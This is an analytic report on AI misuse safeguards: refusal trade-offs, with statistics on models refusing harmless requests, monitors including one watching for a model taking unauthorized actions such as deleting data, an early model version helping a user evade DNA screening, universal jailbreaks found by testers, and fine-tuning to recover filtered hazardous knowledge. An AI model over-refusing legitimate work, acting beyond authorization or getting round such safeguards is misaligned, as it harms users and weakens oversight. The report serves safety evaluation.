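Yuan and colleagues describe a training method that essentially multiplies an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score to get its reward. In an invented example, a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps also scores 1 for safety but 0.6 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the general explanation, which would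 not be an option if the model could only comply or refuse.

OpenAI tested the change by comparing GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, an earlier model it had trained to refuse, and by running controlled experiments internally. In both tests, the model with the new training was safer, especially on dual-use prompts, made less severe mistakes when it failed, and gave substantially more helpful answers. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training.

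The change helps a curious student, who may need only the general explanation, more than a vaccine researcher, who may need the omitted details.

### GPT-5.6 and a tenfold increase in blocking

By July 2026 OpenAI was also treating its main models as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three of them: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this could hinder harmless users, and let people in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a prompt on a less capable model. It said it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards as it learned from real use.

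The tenfold increase in blocks shows how much more often the safeguards intervene, but not how much less misuse gets through. If the amount of misuse stayed the same, the new blocks could all be misuse only if the old safeguards missed at least 90% of it. If the old safeguards caught half, the new ones could catch at most twice as much, so at least 80% of their blocks would fall on something else. Much of that may be dual-use work that OpenAI deliberately blocks, as the phrase "potentially harmful" suggests. A more capable model may also attract more misuse, which could explain part of the increase.

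OpenAI limits cybersecurity use mainly by scale and automation. It allows security education, debugging and a person's own search for flaws in code. It blocks users without special approval from large-scale vulnerability research with AI agents and from developing chained exploits, which combine several flaws into one attack. OpenAI argues that its models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended systems on their own, so wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 depends partly on whether other models could find the same flaw, which a classifier can't easily detect. A classifier can more easily detect that an agent has spent hundreds of steps linking exploits together, although an attacker may try to split such a project across several accounts.

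The monitor still had two stages, but OpenAI added classifiers that read the internal activity of Sol and Terra as the models generate text. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then blocks it or lets it continue. When the second check corrects a false alarm, the user still gets the answer after a short delay.

OpenAI published the monitor's recall on a deliberately difficult test set:

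| | Checking prompts | Checking answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than those for either check alone, which suggests that OpenAI counts a case as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, together they would catch 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cybersecurity cases. In cybersecurity, however, checking prompts adds less than one percentage point to checking answers, so the prompt check misses nearly everything the answer check misses. Another similar check would probably help little. The system card doesn't give a false positive rate for the monitor, so outsiders can't tell how often it flags harmless use at this level of recall.

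OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of them with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely weakened the model. With an early version of the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none with that jailbreak.

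The UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours, and they didn't appear to weaken the model's hacking ability. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Blocking ten times as much activity therefore certainly hindered legitimate users, but its effect on skilled attackers was less certain.

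### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. Two days before the launch on September 3, 2026, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and long-running agents. It expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and planned to keep adjusting the safeguards.

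Some of those interruptions come from a monitor aimed at the model rather than at malicious users. It checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is doing something the user did not authorize, such as deleting data. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review a paused task and continue, but through the API the task stops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company can't always explain an interruption in detail, because it has promised some customers not to keep their data. The card describes the monitor's thresholds as conservative but gives no false alarm rate.

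Astra can also apply two refusal policies. The stricter one refuses most dual-use cyber requests that OpenAI normally allows, and OpenAI uses it for accounts that its monitoring rates as higher risk. This follows from the expected-cost rule even if the blocking threshold stays the same. If the threshold is 0.01% and a request from an ordinary account has a 0.005% chance of being misuse, OpenAI should answer it. If an account's history makes misuse 100 times as likely, the same request has about a 0.5% chance of being misuse, and OpenAI should block it.

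One mistaken judgment about an account can block many legitimate requests. OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement against accounts is coarse and may restrict people doing useful defensive work. A business that serves many people through the API can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can restrict one person instead of the whole business.

The two system cards together show how the balance has shifted in biology. They report how often each model, without its monitors, gave unsafe answers or refused harmless requests:

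| Model | Unsafe answers to severe requests | Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused very few harmless requests but gave somewhat more unsafe answers than GPT-5.5. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, which is evidence of a better trade-off curve, but it refused slightly more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of about one in 100. None of these figures is a user's actual refusal rate, because the monitors block some requests that the model would answer.

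OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), describes Astra as a Pareto improvement, meaning it handles harmful requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones. That claim covers OpenAI's general safety tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found a trade-off when it tested the safeguarded system on BioTIER, a set of harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

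The safeguards thus caught 16.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests and wrongly refused 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. If 1% of biology requests were harmful, the change would be worthwhile if answering a harmful request was more than about 22 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If one in a million were harmful, answering one would have to be more than about 220,000 times as bad. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of either the share of requests that are harmful or the relative harm of the two errors. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also cautioned that the answers the test counts as non-refusals vary considerably in risk.

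A model can also score high on safety just because it refuses a lot. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that OpenAI released later that month, resisted 87.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI noted that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### Changes up to GPT-6.2

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, that it had adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Presumably OpenAI made the boundaries stricter, accepting more refusals to make up for the models' weaker resistance.

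SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related problem that the outside tester found before release. SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous DNA sequences past manufacturers' screening. It tested some versions with the full safeguards and one with the biology classifiers turned off, to see what the model would refuse by itself. Earlier models had refused every request in this setup, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

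SecureBio reported preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. With the full safeguards on, every version had refused every request, so a test of the complete system would have found no difference between the two models. The difference matters when a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, or when OpenAI turns them off for an approved customer.

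In some cases, the early version swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping the user evade screening. This resembles a safe-completion, since the model removed the most dangerous part and tried to remain useful. But a partial answer is safe only if the user would find it hard to supply what the model left out, and SecureBio pointed out that the user could apply the same methods to a dangerous sequence.

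### Filters that customers can adjust

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. Several providers let the businesses that build on their models choose the thresholds for more common kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech.

In late 2025, Google's Gemini API had adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The filters rated the probability that content was unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. Developers could block content rated low or above, medium or above, or only high, or turn the filters off. The filters were off by default for recent Gemini models. Developers could not turn off Google's protections against some core harms, such as content that endangers children.

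The filters on Microsoft's Azure cloud service covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rated content by severity rather than probability, as safe, low, medium or high. By default they blocked medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and answers. Customers could make the filters stricter or allow medium-severity content, but needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off completely.

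The expected-cost rule needs both the probability that a message is harmful and the severity of the harm. A filter based only on probability treats a remark that is almost certainly a mild insult as worse than a message with a 30% chance of being a serious threat, while one based only on severity doesn't distinguish a probable threat from a doubtful one. A customer who sees a single setting called "medium" may not know whether it controls probability or severity.

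Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails offered a similar choice of filter strengths based on the classifier's confidence. At low strength, it blocked only content that the classifier rated as harmful with the highest confidence.

These arrangements make the customer partly responsible for the result. Google warned that it might review applications with looser settings, and Microsoft required customers to follow its code of conduct whatever filters they chose. Blocking a violent scene affects a publisher of crime novels and a homework service for children very differently, and each knows its users better than Google or Microsoft does.

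The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on people outside the business. A business that loosened a filter on pathogen research would gain from every extra answer but suffer almost none of the harm from an epidemic, so it would tend to choose too loose a setting. Providers therefore have a good reason to keep control of such thresholds and relax them only for customers they have checked.

### Which error rates companies publish

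OpenAI publishes how often its models, without their monitors, answer harmful requests and how often they refuse legitimate ones. The Astra system card also includes SecureBio's figures for both errors with the safeguards on. For the monitors themselves, OpenAI has published recall (the share of harmful cases they catch) but not a false positive rate. Anthropic has published figures for both errors for its Constitutional Classifiers, but the only number it gave for the August change to Fable 5's biology classifier was the drop in fallbacks.

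OpenAI has also estimated leakage in ordinary conversations for harms common enough to count. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used an automatic grader to count policy violations. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its rules on harassment, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. The method works poorly for very rare misuse, where the grader's mistakes could outnumber the real cases, and OpenAI acknowledges that its labels are less precise for rare behavior.

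Other companies had disclosed less by late 2025, or in a form that is hard to use. Amazon advertised that its guardrails block up to 88% of harmful content, but without a matching false positive rate. xAI published miss rates for the biology and chemistry filters on its Grok 4.1 model, also without matching false positive rates. Microsoft documented its severity levels but left customers to measure the errors on their own traffic. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported both safety and unjustified refusals, but only as changes from an earlier model.

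In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported how its safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, affected harmful answers and false refusals. In English, checking only the model's answers cut harmful answers by 75% and increased false refusals by 25%. Checking prompts as well led to a slightly larger cut in harmful answers, 86%, but a much larger increase in false refusals, 102%.

These are relative changes, so they don't show whether the second check was worthwhile. If Llama 3 originally gave harmful answers to 10% of harmful prompts and refused 2% of harmless ones, adding the prompt check would have cut harmful answers by another 1.1 percentage points and raised false refusals by about 1.5 points. If the original rates were 1% and 10%, it would have cut harmful answers by about 0.1 points and raised false refusals by 7.7 points.

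## Should verified users get looser settings than the public?

Verified users should usually get looser settings than the public. A provider that has checked who people are and what they work on can assume a lower base rate of misuse among them. A wrong block also tends to hurt them more, because the blocked task is often part of their job. Under the expected-cost rule, each difference favors blocking less.

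### An invented example with two groups

Suppose that ordinary users send a provider 900,000 harmless cybersecurity requests and 100 misuse requests, while security professionals send 100,000 harmless requests and 1 misuse request. Answering a misuse request is as bad as wrongly blocking 10,000 ordinary users, and wrongly blocking a professional is 5 times as bad as wrongly blocking an ordinary user. A strict setting catches 90% of misuse and blocks 40% of harmless requests. A loose one catches 50% and blocks 5%. The total costs, counted in wrong blocks of ordinary users, are:

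| Setting | Ordinary users | Professionals | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Loose | 545,000 | 30,000 | 575,000 |
| Strict | 460,000 | 201,000 | 661,000 |

If the provider has to treat everyone alike, the loose setting gives the lowest total, 575,000. If it can tell the groups apart, it can use the strict setting for ordinary users and stop blocking professionals, which lowers the total by 18%, to 470,000.

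Ordinary users with harmless requests are worse off under the split. The provider now wrongly blocks 360,000 of their requests instead of 45,000 to stop 40 more misuse requests. Trusted access can therefore lead a provider to choose stricter public settings than it otherwise would.

### Programs for security professionals

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft were among the first to get it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. In the meantime, the company chose to admit more organizations. Membership grew from about 50 to roughly 200, and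 new members had to meet security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

A separate Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. In October Anthropic merged the two programs into one with three tiers, which Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes. All three include Mythos models:

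| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing malware |
| Red Team | Organizations only | Authorized penetration tests and simulated attacks as well |
| Specialized | A small group of organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The fewest restrictions |

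In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026), an independent German researcher, describes applying to the older program in September, after a classifier interrupted a coding session that involved no planned offensive work. Applicants show government photo ID, describe their work, and list evidence that anyone can check, which for van de Meer included a personal technical blog. Approval covers an organization's account rather than a person, so it doesn't carry over from a private account to an employer's. Ransomware development and mass data theft stay blocked for everyone.

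OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, also has levels. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how they respond to a request for a working exploit of a published flaw. The default GPT-5.5 flags the request or offers a harmless substitute, such as a tool that checks whether software needs the patch. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but still declines to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialized work under stronger verification, carries out the attack.

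OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more capable, so it differs from GPT-5.5 mostly in how readily it refuses requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI was expanding its cyber defense program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

### Programs for biologists

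OpenAI went further in biology. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a research model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries. OpenAI still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but it did not deploy the real-time monitors that block unsafe answers from its main models.

The main safeguard is control over who gets access. OpenAI reviews whether an applicant has a legitimate scientific mission, a credible use for the model, proper research oversight, and the ability to control access. It also runs business and compliance checks on applicants outside government. Government bodies working on biosecurity and public health have a separate route to access. Once admitted, customers must limit the model to staff who need it. OpenAI monitors their use and can restrict or revoke access.

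This is close to the "no blocking" row for professionals in the invented example. That row is the best of the three only if verified users send fewer than 5 misuse requests. Revoking access can't undo an answer a user has already received, so vetting matters more when there is no real-time blocking.

Anthropic took longer to give biologists trusted access. It promised them this access in August 2026, and its *Claude accelerates protein design* calls launching a program for scientists one of the company's highest priorities. That program, the Life Sciences Verification Program, offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. By November, researchers could apply through it for the newest Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

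The two companies loosened different parts of the system. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so Anthropic can restore a customer's restrictions by turning classifiers back on. OpenAI changed the model itself, so anyone who stole GPT-Rosalind's weights would get a model that already refuses less.

### Impostors and insiders

Looser settings give attackers a reason to steal or buy a verified account. The provider in the example could tolerate a few impostors, because the loose setting is better than the strict one for verified users until they send about 44 misuse requests. But attackers who make the effort to get a verified account are probably more dangerous than average. If each of their requests did ten times as much harm, the strict setting would become better at about 4 misuse requests, and a single one would make the loose setting better than no blocking.

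To make accounts harder to steal, OpenAI requires individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on phishing-resistant login. Organizations can instead attest that their own sign-on system is phishing-resistant. These requirements do little to stop verified users from misusing their accounts or lending them out.

Verifying a user's identity also doesn't show that they have permission to test a particular system. A verified penetration tester can still target a server whose owner hasn't agreed to the test. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have authorization.

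Insiders are the harder problem in biology, because the people most able to misuse a model may have genuine credentials. The scientists Anthropic blocked in the possible weapons cases described earlier might have passed a check that only confirmed they were real scientists.

OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind customers to maintain controls against insider risk, and it looks for use that departs from the approved purpose. A stated purpose makes such use easier to spot. If a lab that joined to study cancer drugs starts asking how viruses spread between animals, the change stands out more than it would on an anonymous account. However, OpenAI largely lets its customers choose the individual users. Delegated checks like these can be weak, as they were on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where outside vendors did the vetting.

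### Who gets left out

Verification favors people who already have a reputation or an established employer. Anthropic's program accepts applications from independent researchers but, according to its help page, limits individuals to the Defense tier. A freelance penetration tester may therefore have to apply as an organization to do the same work as a consulting firm. Someone new to the field may have no blog or record of reported flaws to show.

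The requirements for GPT-Rosalind could exclude small or poorly funded laboratories even when their research is plainly beneficial. OpenAI expects formal governance, role-based access controls and enterprise-grade security, all of which take money and staff. Laboratories in poorer countries are less likely to have them. Anthropic says its June expansion of Glasswing reached more than fifteen countries, but that figure doesn't show how many new members were in poorer countries.

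A provider can help some legitimate users without giving them a less restricted model. Anthropic (2026) now offers free, regular security scans to open-source projects, using its strongest models. In August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A scan gives a maintainer a list of flaws and suggested patches, while the provider keeps control of what the model does. But a scan doesn't help a researcher who needs to take apart new malware or test a hospital's network.

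### Privacy and government influence

Verified users give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer monitoring to get models without the usual filters. By default, using Mythos models requires letting Anthropic keep data for 30 days. That can be a serious obstacle for a security team, whose prompts may describe unpatched flaws.

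The older program excluded accounts for which Anthropic stores no data, although API customers could set up a separate workspace with storage turned on. Anthropic has since let eligible customers keep their no-storage accounts when they use Mythos 5.2. It also plans to run the monitoring on data held in the customer's own infrastructure, which would preserve much of the safety benefit without Anthropic storing the prompts.

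Identity checks can apply to people who never asked for looser settings. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that some users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged may have to submit a government ID, a selfie and a facial template to appeal. An honest user flagged by mistake may therefore have to hand over biometric data. Anthropic says the requirement applies to a small subset of users and gives them an alternative to suspension. Users have criticized the data retention policies of Persona, the company that runs the checks.

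Governments also influence who gets access. Anthropic vets members of its Specialized tier together with the US government. Officials may know about threats that a company can't see, and they have a legitimate interest in who tests a national power grid. But their involvement can disadvantage foreign defenders. After the export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 in June, the government approved its return to a group of US organizations on June 26. DIGIT reports that Anthropic was then still working with officials to restore access for other partners, including international ones. Those partners' work hadn't changed, so they lost legitimate use because of a decision about nationality, not an estimate of misuse.

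### Do these programs justify strict public settings?

Anthropic presents verification as a way to offset its strict public settings. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models "block most cyber work" to limit misuse, but that defenders need its most powerful capabilities. This reasoning works only if most of those defenders can get verified.

In the invented example, the strict setting is best for the public because the professionals have left that group. If half of them failed to get verified, the strict and loose settings would produce about the same loss in the public group, roughly 560,000. If more than half failed, the loose setting would be better. A provider therefore needs to know what share of legitimate specialists it has enrolled. Two hundred organizations could include a large share if many are as big as Amazon, but the published counts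 don't include people who were rejected, gave up or never applied.

The example also shows that verification affects which public setting is best only within a limited range of harm. If answering a misuse request were less than about 7,900 times as bad as wrongly blocking an ordinary user, the loose setting would be best for the public even with every professional verified. If it were more than about 12,100 times as bad, the strict setting would be best for everyone even with no verification, though a trusted access program would still reduce the damage from strict blocking.

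A program for verified users can't offset the legitimate use lost to blocking until people can join it, and Anthropic was still promising wider access for biologists two months after it launched Fable 5.

Legitimate users who can't get verified must settle for a weaker fallback, a partial answer or another company's model. How much they lose depends on the task. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, so the public safeguards reduce performance very little there. For its cybersecurity and protein design tests, Anthropic lists a Mythos score but no Fable score, so the results don't measure the loss in the fields where it is probably largest.

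Restricted access can also give defenders a temporary head start. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that Anthropic, when it expanded Glasswing in June, expected models with similar hacking ability to become more common within six to twelve months. Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, while defenders outside the program had less chance to prepare.

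## How much training data should a developer filter out?

A developer should probably remove nearly everything about a narrow subject instead of removing part of a broad one. Published experiments support this, although they used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Choosing what to filter needs more care than setting a classifier's threshold, because a provider can loosen a classifier for one verified customer, but a filter affects the model's knowledge for everyone.

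### From a word list to a training set

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes a filter in unusual detail. To test what their models still knew, they used questions about "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model extracts technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics. The researchers keep a term only if those papers account for at least 40% of its appearances in a labeled collection of biology papers. This leaves 6,178 terms.
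2. A keyword search checks every document. About 92% contain too few of the terms to raise suspicion and go straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, scores the rest in chunks. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the pipeline drops the whole document.
4. The researchers make up for the missing text, partly with documents that the word list flagged and the classifier approved, so that the model still sees a similar amount of science.

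The pipeline has a cutoff for terms, another for the number of terms in a document, and a third for the classifier's score. O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier cutoff at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the data for the final phase of training. A cutoff of 0.5 removed about 2%. They did little tuning and deliberately erred toward removing too much.

The 98% recall and 44% precision mentioned earlier for this study are for the word list alone, in a test where about 36% of the documents were hazardous. If only 1% of web documents were hazardous, a list that removed 8.4% of all web documents could have a precision of at most 12%. Adding the classifier helps, but the two-stage filter still dropped a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about how to disguise code. The researchers acknowledge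 that their filters probably have high false positive rates, but they did not measure those rates on the actual training data.

### Why mistakes cost more to correct

When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, it retrained the classifier and didn't have to change the model. A developer that chose the wrong training-data filter has to train the model further or retrain it from scratch. One full training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs, for a model that was small by commercial standards. Filtering the data added less than 1% to the computation.

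Measuring the trade-off curve for data filtering is also expensive, because the developer has to train a separate model for each threshold. A hosted provider, by contrast, can run stored traffic through its classifier at a hundred thresholds in an afternoon.

Removing too much data is easier to correct than removing too little. The developer can continue training the model on the removed documents, which Rathi and Radford expect to be reasonably efficient. If hazardous documents got through, the developer must retrain from scratch or try unlearning, which often leaves the knowledge easy to recover. A developer that is unsure how much to filter therefore has some reason to filter strictly, if it keeps the removed documents and can afford the extra training.

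### What *Deep Ignorance* found

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of questions and instructions. The word list alone removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the final phase. Adding the classifier reduced the final-phase figure to 4.96%.

| First phase | Final phase | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
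|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 25% on either hazard test. The multiple-choice version leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the completion version, the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options side by side.

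Every filter lowered the completion score to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the filters removed 35% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The differences between filters are too small to rank them by leakage. With 868 multiple-choice questions, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the researchers trained only one model per filter.

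The results suggest that the classifier is worth using in the final phase. Models lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, the general exam, without it and 0.1 or 1.0 points with it, and those trained with it scored no higher on the tests of hazardous knowledge. Skipping the classifier therefore removed nearly twice as much final-phase data for no clear safety benefit. The researchers also trained a model with the classifier's threshold at 0.5 throughout, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the first phase and 2.02% in the final one. Their table of results omits that model, although it would be the most useful comparison for a developer that wants to lose less.

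The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on papers about hazardous topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous text. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice test, and filtering did slightly better on the completion test. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods such as circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no hazardous content quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

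This resistance is large compared with other methods but small in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. An attacker would also need suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues think getting these could be harder, since the hazard data sets and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make.

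Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking made models less able to use the abstract, whether or not they were also filtered, but no defense worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when an attacker could find and read the same paper. This argument is convincing when the attacker only needs to look up a fact, but less so when they need to apply a difficult paper to a new problem.

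Filtering may also work against only some kinds of harm. The researchers tested a smaller model that others had trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

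### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic's models. They compared six ways of detecting it, from a simple list of names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. They had no labeled documents, so they tested the classifiers on documents that Claude had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples scored 0.94.

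They trained models on data filtered in three ways: with the small classifier alone, with the classifier plus the list of names, and with Claude checking what the classifier flagged. Adding the names made no consistent difference. Adding Claude's check made the filter useless, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Claude had scored well. They chose the small classifier alone. A developer that relied on F1 score and trained only one model would have chosen a bad filter, and might have concluded that filtering in general doesn't work.

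The researchers varied the threshold and plotted the hazardous score against five measures of useful ability. An overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, so they used those subjects to compare filters. With the filter they chose, four of the five measures showed no apparent harm across the thresholds they tried, while the mathematics score rose and fell without a clear pattern.

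Chen and colleagues preferred a threshold of 0.939. Filtering at that threshold cut the model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in any useful ability. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which left two thirds of the measured leakage in place. That may be acceptable if it preserves useful abilities, but they don't estimate the harm from the remaining leakage or the value of the abilities preserved.

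Both experiments replaced the removed text, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. The experiments therefore measured the loss from removing particular content, not from having less data overall. A developer that has already used all the good text it can find might lose more, because it couldn't replace what it removed with text of similar quality.

### Broader filters and larger models

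Several studies in 2026 tested whether filtering still works as models grow. Rathi and Radford extended their medical experiment to models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model trained on document-filtered data predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With token filtering, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. As the filtered models grew, they fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on everything else.

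These results depend on finding most of the hazardous text. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of their training data and left the rest unfiltered, the model learned the forbidden subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. Rathi and Radford found that a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and training a larger model, but the strictest filters reduced performance on every subject.

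Widening the range of subjects a filter covers brings smaller gains. Maiwald and colleagues tested filters on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the data. Their broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8%. In models with 650 million parameters, the narrow filter raised the error in predicting viral proteins by 0.102, and the broad one raised it by 0.161. Per protein removed, the narrow filter had about 70 times as much effect as the additional removals in the broad one. Filtering out some viruses had little effect on the model's performance on others, so a narrow filter also preserves most of the model's capability in harmless virology.

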